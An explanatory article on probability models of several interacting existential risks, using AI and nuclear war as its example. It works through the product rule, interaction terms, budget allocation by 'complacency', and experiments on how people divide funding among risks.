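# Survival-probability models in which several catastrophic risks interact

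## What is a survival-probability model of several risks?

A survival-probability model assigns a probability to each of several dangers that could end or permanently ruin humanity's future, then calculates the chance that humanity gets through a stated period without any of them striking. Philosophers and decision theorists use such models to compare efforts against different dangers, for example to ask whether a given sum would do more good spent on preventing nuclear war or on making artificial intelligence (AI) safe. Because humanity has to survive every danger, the benefit of removing one depends on how likely the others are to strike.

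The running example is AI and nuclear war. Suppose the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 is 25% from AI and 1% from nuclear war, and the two risks are independent. These are round figures for illustration, not estimates, and published estimates vary considerably.

### Existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. This is close to the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), where "humanity" means any intelligent life that originates on Earth. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes several cases other than extinction. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a much smaller population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to take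 permanent control of the world and keep most people in wretched conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for a case with no sudden disaster, in which people permanently lose meaningful agency through gradual institutional change.

Because an existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, a nuclear war that killed billions of people would qualify only if humanity never recovered. Bostrom remarks that one might expect civilisation to rebuild eventually even after a global nuclear war, so anyone who predicts permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would fail. The 1% in the running example is therefore the chance of a nuclear war multiplied by the chance that such a war would be existential. It could come from a 10% chance of war and a 10% chance that the war is existential, or from 50% and 2%.

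To explain why this distinction matters so much, Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He held that the difference between the two wars is far greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If he is right, nearly all of the loss in an existential catastrophe is the loss of the future that humanity would otherwise have had.

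Existential risks differ from ordinary ones because that future can be lost only once. If a shipowner has two ships worth $100 million each, one with a 25% chance of sinking this year and the other with a 1% chance, the expected loss is $25 million plus $1 million, or $26 million. The possibility that both ships sink in the same year doesn't change that figure, because the second sinking would cost the owner as much as the first. If instead a single $100 million ship faces a 25% chance of a fatal storm and an independent 1% chance of a fatal fire, the expected loss is slightly less than $26 million, because the ship cannot sink twice.

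Existential risks resemble the storm and the fire. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, say that once one existential catastrophe has happened, it matters much less which others happen too. They are right to say "much less" rather than "not at all". If civilisation collapsed for good and the survivors later died out, the extinction would be a further loss, but a small one compared with the loss from the collapse. The simplest model treats this further loss as zero.

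### The product rule

If nothing is left to lose after the first catastrophe, the quantity of interest is the survival probability, the chance that no existential catastrophe occurs in the period. Call the risks p₁ and p₂. The chance of surviving the first danger is 1 − p₁ and the chance of surviving the second is 1 − p₂. When the risks are independent, the chance of surviving both is the product:

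survival probability = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

In the running example this is 0.75 × 0.99 = 0.7425, or 74.25%. Total risk, the chance that at least one existential catastrophe occurs, is one minus that, or 25.75%. (The shipowner with one ship expects to lose 25.75 million dollars.) Adding 25% and 1% gives 26%, which is slightly too high. Listing all four cases shows why the two figures differ by a quarter of a percentage point.

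| | Nuclear war would not cause a catastrophe (99%) | Nuclear war would cause a catastrophe (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| **AI would not cause a catastrophe (75%)** | 74.25% | 0.75% |
| **AI would cause a catastrophe (25%)** | 24.75% | 0.25% |

The bottom right-hand cell covers the histories in which either danger would have been enough on its own. Adding the two risks counts this cell twice, once under AI and once under nuclear war. The headings use "would" because after an AI catastrophe there may be nobody left to fight a nuclear war.

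That quarter-point difference is small, and for small risks, adding them is nearly as accurate as multiplying the survival chances. Two risks of 1% give a total risk of 1.99% by multiplication, compared with 2% by addition. The difference grows with the size of the risks. Two risks of 50% add up to a 100% chance of catastrophe, but multiplication gives a 25% chance of survival. Each further risk adds another factor to the product. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) applies this formula to civilisations in general, each facing N independent threats. It deliberately assumes no knowledge of the threats, treating every survival rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely for each one. The average chance of surviving any one threat is then one half, and the chance of surviving all of them is (1/2)^N, or about 6% for four threats. That figure reflects the starting assumption more than anything known about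 the threats, but it shows how quickly the chance of survival falls as threats are added.

This mathematics is also used outside the study of catastrophic risks. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST, reliability theory began as a tool for nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers. Engineers use the same rule for any machine that needs all of its parts. If a computer's processing unit contains two microprocessors and both must work, the unit's chance of lasting a given time is one microprocessor's chance multiplied by the other's. Engineers sometimes call this multiplication rule Lusser's law, after the reliability pioneer Robert Lusser. NAVSEA, the US Navy's engineering command, traces what was probably the first reliability model to the German team that developed the V-1 missile in the Second World War.

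Two dangers are independent if the outcome of one doesn't change the probability of the other. In the example, the nuclear risk is 1% whether AI goes well or badly. With or without independence, the chance of surviving both dangers is the chance of surviving AI multiplied by the chance of surviving nuclear war *given* that humanity survives AI. Because the example assumes independence, the second factor is 99%. If it were 98%, because a world that had come safely through the arrival of advanced AI was more prone to nuclear war, the survival probability would be 73.5%.

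Some authors add risks anyway. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) splits the risk in each century into biological and non-biological parts and adds them, assuming for simplicity that the two kinds of catastrophe never happen in the same century. This assumption makes the risks dependent, because one catastrophe then rules out the other in that century. In the running example, adding the risks would give a combined risk of 26%. This method causes little error when one of the risks is small, but it removes the overlap that makes risks interact.

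### Describing a cut in a risk

Suppose that a treaty halves the nuclear risk, from 1% to 0.5%. The absolute reduction, measured in percentage points, is half a point. The relative reduction, measured as a fraction of the original risk, is 50%. Taking the same half point off the AI risk would be a relative reduction of only 2%. Thorstad warns that a phrase such as "a 20% reduction" can mean either kind.

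The treaty cuts the risk of nuclear war by half a point, but it raises the survival probability by only 0.375 points, from 74.25% to 0.75 × 0.995 = 74.625%. The rest of the benefit falls in histories where AI causes a catastrophe anyway. An action's background risk is the risk from every danger other than the one it reduces. For the treaty, this is the 25% risk from AI, and for a project that makes AI safer, it is the 1% risk from nuclear war.

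### Risk over many periods

A probability of catastrophe means little without a length of time attached. Period risk is the chance of catastrophe in one period, such as a century, and cumulative risk is the chance of at least one catastrophe over many periods. The product rule links them, with centuries in the place of dangers: humanity lasts a hundred centuries only if it survives each of them. If the risk is r in every century, the cumulative risk over N centuries is

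cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

If the risk is 1% per century, the cumulative risk is 1.99% over two centuries and about 9.6% over ten. Over a hundred centuries it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Adding the risks for each century would give 100%, which is wrong for the same reason that 26% was wrong. The sum counts a catastrophe in the sixtieth century even if one has already happened in the twelfth.

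A century is too coarse a unit for questions about what happens first within it. For those questions, the useful quantity is the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. NIST compares it to a car's speedometer reading, which can change from one instant to the next. The rate counts only survivors, so if a hundred pumps go into service and twenty fail in the first year and eight in the second, the second year's rate is eight out of the remaining eighty, or 10%.

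The 25% risk from AI over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 corresponds to a constant hazard rate of about 0.39% a year. Dividing 25 by 74 gives 0.34%, which is too low because it ignores the shrinking share of possible histories that are still free of catastrophe each year. The 1% nuclear risk corresponds to about 0.014% a year. Hazard rates for independent risks add up, so the combined rate is about 0.40% a year, which over 74 years gives the same survival probability of 74.25%. Adding hazard rates is equivalent to multiplying survival chances, but uses the logarithms of the probabilities.

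### What the simplest model assumes

The sum 0.75 × 0.99 rests on four assumptions, and later sections relax each of them in turn.

- The risks are independent.
- The probabilities are fixed. Each risk is a single known number, and only an action aimed at that risk changes it.
- There is one period. The model ignores both the order of events before 2100 and everything after it.
- Every existential catastrophe is equally bad, and final.

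Reliability engineers routinely make two of these assumptions. The models in NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"?* for calculating a system's reliability from that of its parts require that the parts fail independently and that the first failure brings down the whole system. An engineer can often test whether this is true of a pump, but nobody can test it on a civilisation, so for existential risks the assumptions have to be justified by argument.

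The argument for equal badness is fairly good. The EA Forum's *Total existential risk*, a reference entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, accepts that a permanent collapse of civilisation might be somewhat better or worse than extinction. But it considers this difference very small compared with how far both fall short of a future in which humanity realises its potential. The entry gives two exceptions. The first is a catastrophe that fills the future with vast suffering, which could be much worse than extinction. The second involves technologies that are both dangerous and promising. AI adds to existential risk but may also bring humanity closer to its potential, and total risk counts only the danger. Thorstad avoids some of these complications by modelling only extinction.

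### The chance of survival and the worth of survival

A survival-probability model calculates how much an action raises the chance of survival, not how much survival is worth. Discussions of existential risk often confuse these two questions. The treaty that halves the nuclear risk raises the chance of survival by 0.375 percentage points. This figure follows from the product rule and the assumed probabilities, and calculating it requires no view about the value of the future.

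The answer to the second question depends on how many lives survival would secure. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth at a time for another billion years, at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length lie ahead. On that figure, the treaty is worth 37.5 trillion lives in expectation. If survival secured only one more century, containing ten billion lives, the treaty would be worth 37.5 million. Its value differs by a factor of a million between the two cases, although it raises the chance of survival by the same amount in both.

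In *Better Futures*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, distinguishes two quantities. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if humanity survives. The value of the future is the product of the two (*Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*), and some actions may improve Flourishing without changing Surviving. This matters for Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome free of existential catastrophe. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) reply that the rule would be sound if likely futures were either extremely good or comparatively worthless. They doubt that futures fall into these two groups, because the values, institutions and distributions of power that become locked in could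 make one future in which humanity survives far better than another.

There is also deeper disagreement about the second factor. Greaves points out that early extinction naturally comes out as enormously bad if the goodness of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. This is much less clear on views that count only effects on particular people, or that strongly prioritize preventing suffering. Even someone who accepts the summing view has to say how long the future will be. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives requires humanity to last another billion years, which is ten million centuries, each with its own period risk. Thorstad's main objection to the figure is that a small cut in risk today does very little to secure those lives.

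## Why do reductions in separate risks not add up?

A treaty that halves nuclear risk raises the probability of survival by less than it reduces nuclear risk, because AI could still cause a catastrophe. Nuclear risk lowers the value of AI safety work in the same way, though by much less. An analyst who measures the benefit of each programme separately and adds the results will therefore get the wrong total, which can be too low or too high depending on how the benefits are measured.

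### The gain from two cuts

Let sₐ be the chance of surviving AI and sₙ the chance of surviving nuclear war. The risks are independent, so the survival probability is sₐ × sₙ. Suppose an action cuts the nuclear risk by dₙ, an absolute reduction. The chance of surviving nuclear war rises to sₙ + dₙ, the survival probability rises to sₐ × (sₙ + dₙ), and the difference is

gain from the nuclear cut = dₙ × sₐ

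By the same steps, cutting the AI risk by dₐ raises the survival probability by dₐ × sₙ. If both cuts happen, the new survival probability is (sₐ + dₐ) × (sₙ + dₙ). Multiplying this out and subtracting the original sₐ × sₙ leaves

gain from both cuts = dₐ × sₙ + dₙ × sₐ + dₐ × dₙ

Here dₐ × sₙ is the gain in survival probability from the AI cut alone, and dₙ × sₐ is the gain from the nuclear cut alone. The interaction term, dₐ × dₙ, is the extra gain from making both cuts.

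Each part of the total gain comes from a different set of possible histories. The gain from the AI cut alone comes from histories in which the AI work prevents a catastrophe and nuclear war would not have caused one. The gain from the nuclear cut alone comes from histories in which the nuclear work prevents a catastrophe and AI would not have caused one. The interaction term covers histories in which both dangers would have caused a catastrophe and the two actions prevent both, so neither action would have helped without the other.

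Suppose that safety research lowers the AI risk from 25% to 20%, and the treaty again lowers the nuclear risk from 1% to 0.5%. Alone, the research would raise the survival probability by 0.05 × 0.99, or 4.95 percentage points, and the treaty would raise it by 0.375 points. The interaction term adds 0.05 × 0.005, or 0.025 points, for a total gain of 5.35 points, from 74.25% to 79.6%. The interaction term is less than half a percent of that gain, so anyone interested only in the total could ignore it. It matters more for the treaty, which adds 0.4 points instead of 0.375 once the research has succeeded, an increase of one fifteenth.

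### An exaggerated case

Larger risks make the effect easier to see. Suppose the risk from AI is 50% and the risk from nuclear war is 20%. Eliminating both raises the survival probability from 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to 1, a gain of 0.6. If we imagine 100 equally likely histories, they divide between the two dangers as follows.

| What would cause a catastrophe | Histories out of 100 | What it takes to save them |
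|---|---|---|
| Neither danger | 40 | Nothing |
| AI only | 40 | Eliminating the AI risk |
| Nuclear war only | 10 | Eliminating the nuclear risk |
| Either danger on its own | 10 | Eliminating both risks |

Eliminating only the AI risk saves 40 of the 100 histories, and eliminating only the nuclear risk saves 10. These add up to 50, a gain of 0.5 in survival probability, but eliminating both risks saves 60. The sum leaves out the ten histories in the bottom row, which are saved only if both risks are eliminated.

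The analyst could instead measure each programme as if the other had already succeeded. With no nuclear risk left, eliminating the AI risk saves 50 histories. With no AI risk left, eliminating the nuclear risk saves 20. These add up to 70, or a gain of 0.7, but only 60 histories needed saving. This time the sum counts the ten histories in the bottom row twice.

Measuring the programmes one after the other gives the right total, 0.6, in either order. If the AI programme comes first, it gains 0.4 and the nuclear programme then gains 0.2. If the nuclear programme comes first, it gains 0.1 and the AI programme then gains 0.5. The order determines which programme gets credit for the ten shared histories, and the mathematics doesn't favour either order. Splitting those histories evenly, which is a reasonable convention, would credit 0.45 to the AI programme and 0.15 to the nuclear programme.

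### Complements that are easy to double count

Economists call two goods complements if having one makes the other more valuable, as with a left shoe and a right shoe. Cuts in independent existential risks are also complements, because each is worth more once the other has been made. Together they are worth more than the sum of what each would be worth alone, but an estimate can still overstate their combined value.

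The overstatement arises because people usually quote the reduction in each risk instead of the gain in survival. In the exaggerated case, an organisation working on nuclear war would report a reduction of 20 points, which equals the gain in survival only if the AI risk has already been eliminated. An organisation working on AI would report 50 points, which equals the gain only if the nuclear risk has already been eliminated. Either figure could be right, but not both, because only one of the programmes can come last.

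When risks are only partly cut, adding the reported figures usually gives a larger error than adding the gains from each cut alone. The research cuts the risk it targets by 5 points and the treaty cuts its own by 0.5, for a total of 5.5. Together they raise the probability of survival by 5.35 points, so the reported figures overstate the gain by 0.15 points. The gains from each cut alone add up to 5.325 points, which is only 0.025 too low. Most of the overstatement comes from cases in which the treaty works but AI causes a catastrophe anyway.

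This is one reason why Elga and colleagues advise against presenting options for reducing existential risk one at a time. The value of each option depends on which others are chosen, whereas a shopper can compare groceries by price per ounce because the value of one item hardly depends on what else is in the cart. They suggest showing decision-makers complete plans instead, with the amount of money that goes to each risk and how far the plan would lower total risk. That total reduction already includes the interaction terms, so nobody has to work them out or decide which programme came first.

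### Why a point off the larger risk is worth more

In the running example, reducing the AI risk by one percentage point raises survival by 0.99 points, because the nuclear risk reduces the benefit by 1%. Reducing the nuclear risk by one point raises survival by only 0.75 points, because the AI risk reduces the benefit by 25%. A one-point reduction in the AI risk therefore raises survival 0.99/0.75 = 1.32 times as much as a one-point reduction in the nuclear risk.

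A high risk from AI reduces the value of work on every other danger, because it is part of their background risk. It does not reduce the value of work on AI in this way, since a danger's background risk excludes the danger itself. The table shows how the discount on nuclear work grows with the AI risk when the nuclear risk is held at 1%.

| AI risk | Gain in survival from one point off the nuclear risk | Discount on nuclear work | Value of an AI point, in nuclear points |
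|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 points | 1% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.90 points | 10% | 1.10 |
| 25% | 0.75 points | 25% | 1.32 |
| 50% | 0.50 points | 50% | 1.98 |
| 90% | 0.10 points | 90% | 9.90 |

The discount equals the AI risk, whatever the size of the nuclear risk. The values in the last column rise slowly and then steeply because they are divided by the chance of surviving AI. If the AI risk were 99%, eliminating a 1% nuclear risk would lower total risk only from 99.01% to 99%. Adding the two risks would give a starting total of 100%, which would make the reduction look 100 times as large as it is.

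Elga and colleagues give an example in which cutting the larger of two risks by 5 percentage points improves humanity's overall chance of survival more than cutting the smaller one by 40. Humanity has a 4% chance of surviving the first catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving the second, so its chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% brings that overall chance to 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% brings it only to 3.2%.

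The comparison changes again when whole risks are eliminated rather than single percentage points. In the running example, eliminating the AI risk would raise survival by 24.75 points, and eliminating the nuclear risk would raise it by 0.75. The first gain is 33 times the second, although the AI risk is only 25 times the nuclear risk. The gains are proportional to the odds of each catastrophe, meaning its risk divided by the chance of surviving it. The odds are 25 to 75, or 1/3, for AI and 1 to 99, or 1/99, for nuclear, and 1/3 is 33 times 1/99. The same ratio applies to any equal relative reduction, such as a tenth off the AI risk compared with a tenth off the nuclear risk.

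### Logarithms add, but values do not

When the survival probability is the product of the separate survival chances, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. In the exaggerated case, the natural logarithm of 0.4 is −0.916, which is −0.693 for AI plus −0.223 for nuclear war. Eliminating the AI risk adds 0.693 and eliminating the nuclear risk adds 0.223, in either order and with no interaction term. Logarithmic scores for programmes that address different risks can therefore be added in this model, but the total is the change in the logarithm of the survival probability, not in the probability itself.

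The logarithmic scores add up, but they are not proportional to value. If survival secures a future containing a fixed number of lives, the expected number of lives is proportional to the survival probability, not to its logarithm. Eliminating the nuclear risk scores 0.223 whether it raises survival from 40% to 50% or from 80% to 100%, but it adds twice as many expected lives in the second case. Raising survival from 0.1% to 1% scores the same as raising it from 10% to 100%, although the second change is worth a hundred times as much.

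Logarithms remain useful for choosing between complete plans, because the plan with the highest logarithm of survival probability also has the highest survival probability. In the example with chances of 4% and 40%, one option multiplies the survival probability by 2.25 and the other by 2, so their scores are 0.81 and 0.69 and the ranking is right. But we need the actual change in survival probability, which the scores don't give, to decide whether either option justifies its cost or whether the money would do more good in a hospital.

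Uncertainty about the risks causes a further problem, because averaging the logarithms of survival rates does not give the average survival rate. *Universal Doomsday*, which treats every survival rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, uses logarithms to work out how the overall survival rate is distributed. It replaces each rate with minus its logarithm, so that a product of N unknown rates becomes a sum of N unknown numbers, which follows the Erlang distribution. Each number averages 1, so the sum for four threats averages 4, which corresponds to a survival rate of e⁻⁴, or about 1.8%. But the average survival rate for four threats is 6.25%, more than three times as high. Anyone calculating an expected survival rate therefore has to convert the logarithms back into probabilities before averaging.

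### Does the effect matter when risks are small?

The philosopher Toby Ord discusses how risks combine in Appendix D of *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. Elga cites the appendix in an EA Forum post about his paper with Zhu and Griffiths, when discussing how the best use of resources depends, counterintuitively, on the existing chances of survival. According to Elga, Ord also notes that this dependence makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero.

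*A Critique of The Precipice*, written as an exercise in finding faults with the book's sixth chapter, describes the mathematics of combining risks as very solid, but it compares two risks using the simple ratio of their probabilities. It concludes that if the chance of extinction is 1 in 6 from AI and 1 in 100,000 from an asteroid, eliminating the AI risk is at least 17,000 times as valuable as eliminating the asteroid risk. The ratio of the odds is about 20,000, so "at least" is correct. The simple ratio is too low by about a sixth, which hardly matters when the risks differ by a factor of thousands.

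Vasco Grilo, commenting on Elga's post, argued that simple addition is good enough in practice. The post's example had three risks of 98%, 91% and 57%, which together leave a survival probability of 0.0774%. Grilo puts humanity's chance of avoiding near-term extinction close to 100% and thinks each potential cause is very unlikely to produce it. In that case, the benefit of a set of programmes is roughly the sum of their individual reductions in risk. When Elga agreed that the departure from simple addition is slight for risks very close to zero, Grilo replied that 10% is low enough.

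To support this, Grilo writes the gain from two cuts in the form derived above, then simplifies it. If both risks are at most 10%, the chances of surviving them, sₐ and sₙ, are at least 90%, so Grilo treats them as roughly 1. If the amounts of money are relatively small, the cuts are small too, so Grilo drops the interaction term. The gain is then roughly dₐ + dₙ, the sum of the cuts.

Elga replied by calculating how much the choice of risk matters. Suppose the chances of surviving two risks are s₁ and s₂, where s₁ is the lower. The same small increase does more good when applied to s₁, and the advantage is s₂/s₁ − 1. The advantage is 10% if the chances are 90% and 99%, and about 24% if they are 80% and 99%. Elga accepted that the difference is modest for risks that humanity has more than a 90% chance of surviving. In the running example, the chances are 75% and 99%, so the advantage is 32%.

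Grilo's two simplifications are not equally safe. Dropping the interaction term is nearly always harmless for small programmes, because two cuts of one percentage point each interact by only a hundredth of a point. Treating the survival chances as 1 is less safe, because the error stays the same proportion of a programme's benefit however small the programme is. With an AI risk of 25%, a treaty loses a quarter of its value whether it removes a thousandth of a point of nuclear risk or half a point. The dispute therefore depends on whether any of the risks is large.

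Grilo thinks both risks are clearly below 10% in reality, but was writing about human extinction, which is narrower than existential catastrophe. Someone could agree that AI is very unlikely to kill everyone by 2100 and still think a permanent loss of human control over the future is much more likely. That possibility also reduces the value of preventing nuclear war.

A limit of 10% per risk is also less reassuring when there are many risks. If humanity faced ten independent risks of 10% each, its chance of surviving any nine of them would be 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Cutting the tenth risk by one percentage point would then raise the overall chance of survival by only about 0.39 points. The ranking of the ten risks wouldn't change, because the same factor applies to each, but the case for spending money on any of them rather than on something else would be weaker. Dangers in later centuries also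 add to the background risk, and Thorstad lists ignoring background risk as one of three mistakes that inflate estimates of the value of reducing existential risk.

The correction changes which of two risks is better to reduce only if the options are fairly close. Suppose the same money could take 0.6 points off the nuclear risk or 0.5 points off the AI risk. By simple addition, the nuclear work is better. But in the running example, the nuclear work would raise survival by 0.45 points and the AI work by 0.495, so the AI work is better. If the money could eliminate the nuclear risk, survival would rise by 0.75 points, and the nuclear work would be better. With both risks at 10% or less, as Grilo assumes, a point off one is never worth more than 1.11 points off the other, so simple addition gives the wrong choice only when the two cuts are within about 11% of each other.

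## How should a budget be divided among several risks?

The best way to divide a budget among several risks depends on how likely humanity is to survive each one and how much a given sum would raise that chance. Elga and colleagues worked out the best division for a simple model in which every dollar spent on a risk does as much good as the one before it, then tested whether people come close to it.

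### The model

Humanity faces several independent risks. For each risk i, sᵢ is the chance of surviving it without any new spending, and aᵢ, the risk's addressability, is the amount by which one unit of money raises that chance. If the funder spends vᵢ on the risk, then

chance of surviving risk i = sᵢ + aᵢ × vᵢ

The amounts spent add up to a fixed budget T, which is too small to eliminate any of the risks. The aim is to maximize the product of the survival chances.

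The chance of surviving each risk equals aᵢ × (sᵢ/aᵢ + vᵢ). The overall survival probability is therefore the product of all the addressabilities, which the funder cannot change, multiplied by the product of the terms in brackets. This means the best division depends on only one number for each risk, the ratio cᵢ = sᵢ/aᵢ, which Elga and colleagues call its complacency. Complacency is the amount of money it would cost, at the current rate, to raise the chance of survival from zero to its present level. It is high when humanity is already likely to survive the risk, or when money does little to improve that chance.

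The terms in brackets have a fixed total, because the complacencies are given and the spending adds up to the budget. A product of numbers with a fixed total is largest when the numbers are as equal as possible, just as a rectangle with a given perimeter has the largest area when it is a square. So the funder should spend on the risk with the lowest complacency until its term equals the next lowest, then spend equally on both until their terms equal the third lowest, and so on until the money runs out.

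Suppose humanity has a 0.3 chance of surviving risk A and a 0.6 chance of surviving risk B. Spending the whole budget of 1 on A would add 0.3 to the chance of surviving A, and spending it all on B would add 0.4 to the chance of surviving B. The complacencies are 0.3/0.3 = 1 for A and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for B. The first half of the budget goes to A, which raises A's complacency to 1.5, the same as B's. The other half is split equally, so A gets 0.75 in total and B gets 0.25.

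| Spending on A | Spending on B | Chance of surviving A | Chance of surviving B | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.525 | 0.7 | 0.3675 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

(The bottom row is a limiting case, since the budget would be just enough to eliminate risk B.) Someone who added up the reductions in risk would spend everything on B, where money removes the most percentage points, but this is the worst of the four ways to spend the budget.

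For any number of risks, list them from the lowest complacency to the highest. If the best plan funds the first k of them, and c̄ is the average complacency of those k, then each funded risk gets

vᵢ = T/k + (c̄ − cᵢ)

This is an equal share of the budget, plus the amount by which the risk's complacency falls below the average. k is the largest number for which every funded risk gets a positive amount. In the example, k is 2 and the average complacency is 1.25, so A gets 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 and B gets 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

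The ratio also explains why, in Elga and colleagues' example, raising a 4% chance of survival to 9% does more good than raising a 40% chance to 80%. If either change would use up the whole budget, the complacencies are 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 for the first and 0.4/0.4 = 1 for the second. If the funder can divide the money, spending 60% on the first change and 40% on the second raises the two chances to 7% and 56%. The overall probability of survival is then 3.92%, compared with 3.6% for the better single change.

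### When is it worth splitting the money?

With two risks, the formula subtracts the gap between their complacencies from the budget and gives half of the remainder to the risk with the higher complacency. If the gap is at least as large as the budget, all the money should go to the risk with the lower complacency.

When a budget can reduce each risk by only a few percentage points, the gap between their complacencies is nearly always larger than the budget. If the whole budget in the running example could take one percentage point off either the AI risk or the nuclear risk, the complacencies, measured in units of that budget, would be 0.75/0.01 = 75 for AI and 0.99/0.01 = 99 for nuclear war. The gap is 24 times the budget, so the whole budget should go to reducing the AI risk. If returns stayed the same, a funder should spend nothing on reducing the nuclear risk until the AI risk had also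 fallen to 1%.

Splitting the budget makes sense only in a very narrow range of cases. If the budget could reduce the AI risk by 0.5 percentage points, the complacency for AI would be 150. Splitting the money would then be best only if the complacency for nuclear work were between 149 and 151, which means that the budget could reduce the nuclear risk by between about 0.656 and 0.664 points. If the possible reduction in nuclear risk were smaller, all the money should go to AI, and if it were larger, all the money should go to nuclear work. Even in the middle of the range, splitting the budget adds less than a thousandth of a percentage point to the survival probability.

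Vasco Grilo, replying to Elga, gave similar advice using simple addition. If returns don't diminish, Grilo would spend everything on the risk that falls by the most percentage points per dollar. For small budgets, the two methods differ only in which risk they put first, because simple addition ranks risks by aᵢ and the product rule by aᵢ/sᵢ.

Splitting a small budget when it should all go to one risk is not a disastrous mistake. If the money could lower either risk by one percentage point, spending it all on AI would raise the probability of survival by 0.99 points. An even split would raise it by 0.87 points, about 12% less.

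### How people divide the money

In the first experiment by Elga and colleagues, in November 2023, 783 Americans played the executive director of an organisation working to reduce existential risk. Each participant solved six problems, each of which described three independent disasters and gave the chance of each disaster and how far the full budget would reduce it. The participant then divided a hypothetical $100 million among the three to minimise the chance that any of them would happen.

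The researchers built a pool of 120 problems by starting from the answers. They listed 120 ways to divide a budget among three risks, from everything on one risk to a nearly even split. For each division, they generated random survival chances and addressabilities until they found a problem for which that division was very nearly the best answer, so no single habit, such as always splitting evenly or always backing one risk, would work on every problem.

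Participants spread the money too evenly. Entropy measures how even a division is, from 0 when one risk gets everything to about 1.10 when three risks get equal shares. The best divisions had an average entropy of 0.83, while the participants' divisions averaged 1.03. A 50–30–20 split has an entropy of 1.03, and a 70–20–10 split has an entropy of 0.80. Some of the difference may come from averaging, since the paper describes a bias in mean allocations. If half the participants put everything on one risk and half put everything on another, the average is an even split between the two, even though no one divided the money that way.

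To find out what people were neglecting, the researchers fitted a rule of thumb that scores each risk and converts the scores into shares of the budget. A risk scores higher if it is more addressable and lower if the chance of surviving it is already high. The weights were 3.63 on survival and 2.98 on addressability when the rule was fitted to the best answers, and 0.97 and 2.39 when it was fitted to the participants' answers. Participants therefore gave addressability about four-fifths of the weight it had in the best answers, but gave the existing chance of survival only about a quarter. They weren't simply adding up the risks, because that would have meant spending the whole budget on the most addressable one, and this pattern fitted their answers poorly.

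A second experiment, in January 2024, presented the same problems in two other ways and brought the total to 2,072 participants. One group of 797 people read how much each project would raise the chance of avoiding a disaster, instead of how much it would lower the chance of one. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply the chance of avoiding each disaster. This factor equals 1 + T/cᵢ, so the risk with the largest factor always has the lowest complacency.

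Neither version helped. In the group that saw the multiplying factors, 59% of recruits failed a check on whether they were following the task, compared with about a third in the other groups. Those who passed still did no better. The weight on survival fell to 0.34 in the first group and 0.40 in the second, and the correlation between participants' answers and the best answers fell from 0.74 in the original experiment to 0.52 in both groups.

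Elga and colleagues conclude that the wording made little difference, but one of their tests could not have detected a difference. It compares the average share of the budget that a risk received under each wording. That average is always one third, because the three shares in every problem add up to the whole budget. The correlations between the groups' answers, which range from 0.83 to 0.90, are better evidence that people answered similarly.

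*The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2022) reports the opposite bias in nine experiments with 3,653 participants. In one, people won a small bonus only if two independent events both happened, and they could raise the chance of one event by doing a dull typing task. Participants agreed to do the typing 59% of the time when it raised the chance of the less likely event, but only 49% when it raised the chance of the more likely one, even though the two improvements were equally valuable. In another experiment, they still favoured the less likely event when improving the other would have raised their overall chance of winning more.

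Differences in design could account for some of this conflict. Lewis and colleagues asked people to accept or reject a single improvement, or to choose between two, whereas Elga and colleagues asked them to divide money among three risks. Lewis and colleagues also excluded many inattentive participants, and found signs that these people, unlike the others, tended to favour whichever improvement was larger in percentage points. Both sets of experiments suggest that people struggle with products of probabilities, but they don't establish which way a real funder would err.

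The results also raise a doubt about Elga and colleagues' advice to show decision-makers complete plans. The bias remained when Lewis and colleagues showed participants the overall chance of success that each improvement would produce. But participants judged one improvement at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias would remain if they compared complete plans side by side.

### Diminishing returns

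Elga and colleagues told their participants that returns were linear, but they accept that this is unrealistic in most situations. The first million dollars spent on a problem usually does more good than the hundredth. These diminishing returns give a much stronger reason to split a budget than the product rule does.

Missile defence has the same all-or-nothing structure, and its returns diminish quickly. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models a defender who must divide interceptors among several incoming missiles. If each interceptor misses a given missile with probability q, x interceptors all miss it with probability qˣ. A second interceptor helps only when the first one misses. Suppose a ship has four interceptors, each of which misses half the time, and faces two missiles. Firing two at each missile stops both with probability 0.75 × 0.75, or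 56%. Firing three at one and one at the other lowers that probability to 44%, and firing all four at one missile leaves the other certain to hit.

Chen and colleagues prove that an even split is optimal when the threats are identical, and they consider it sound when the defender doesn't know which threats are harder to stop. For a defender who does know, they recommend a rule that accounts for difficulty. People who spread their money too evenly in the existential-risk experiments may have been following a habit that works well under diminishing returns, even though they were told that returns were constant.

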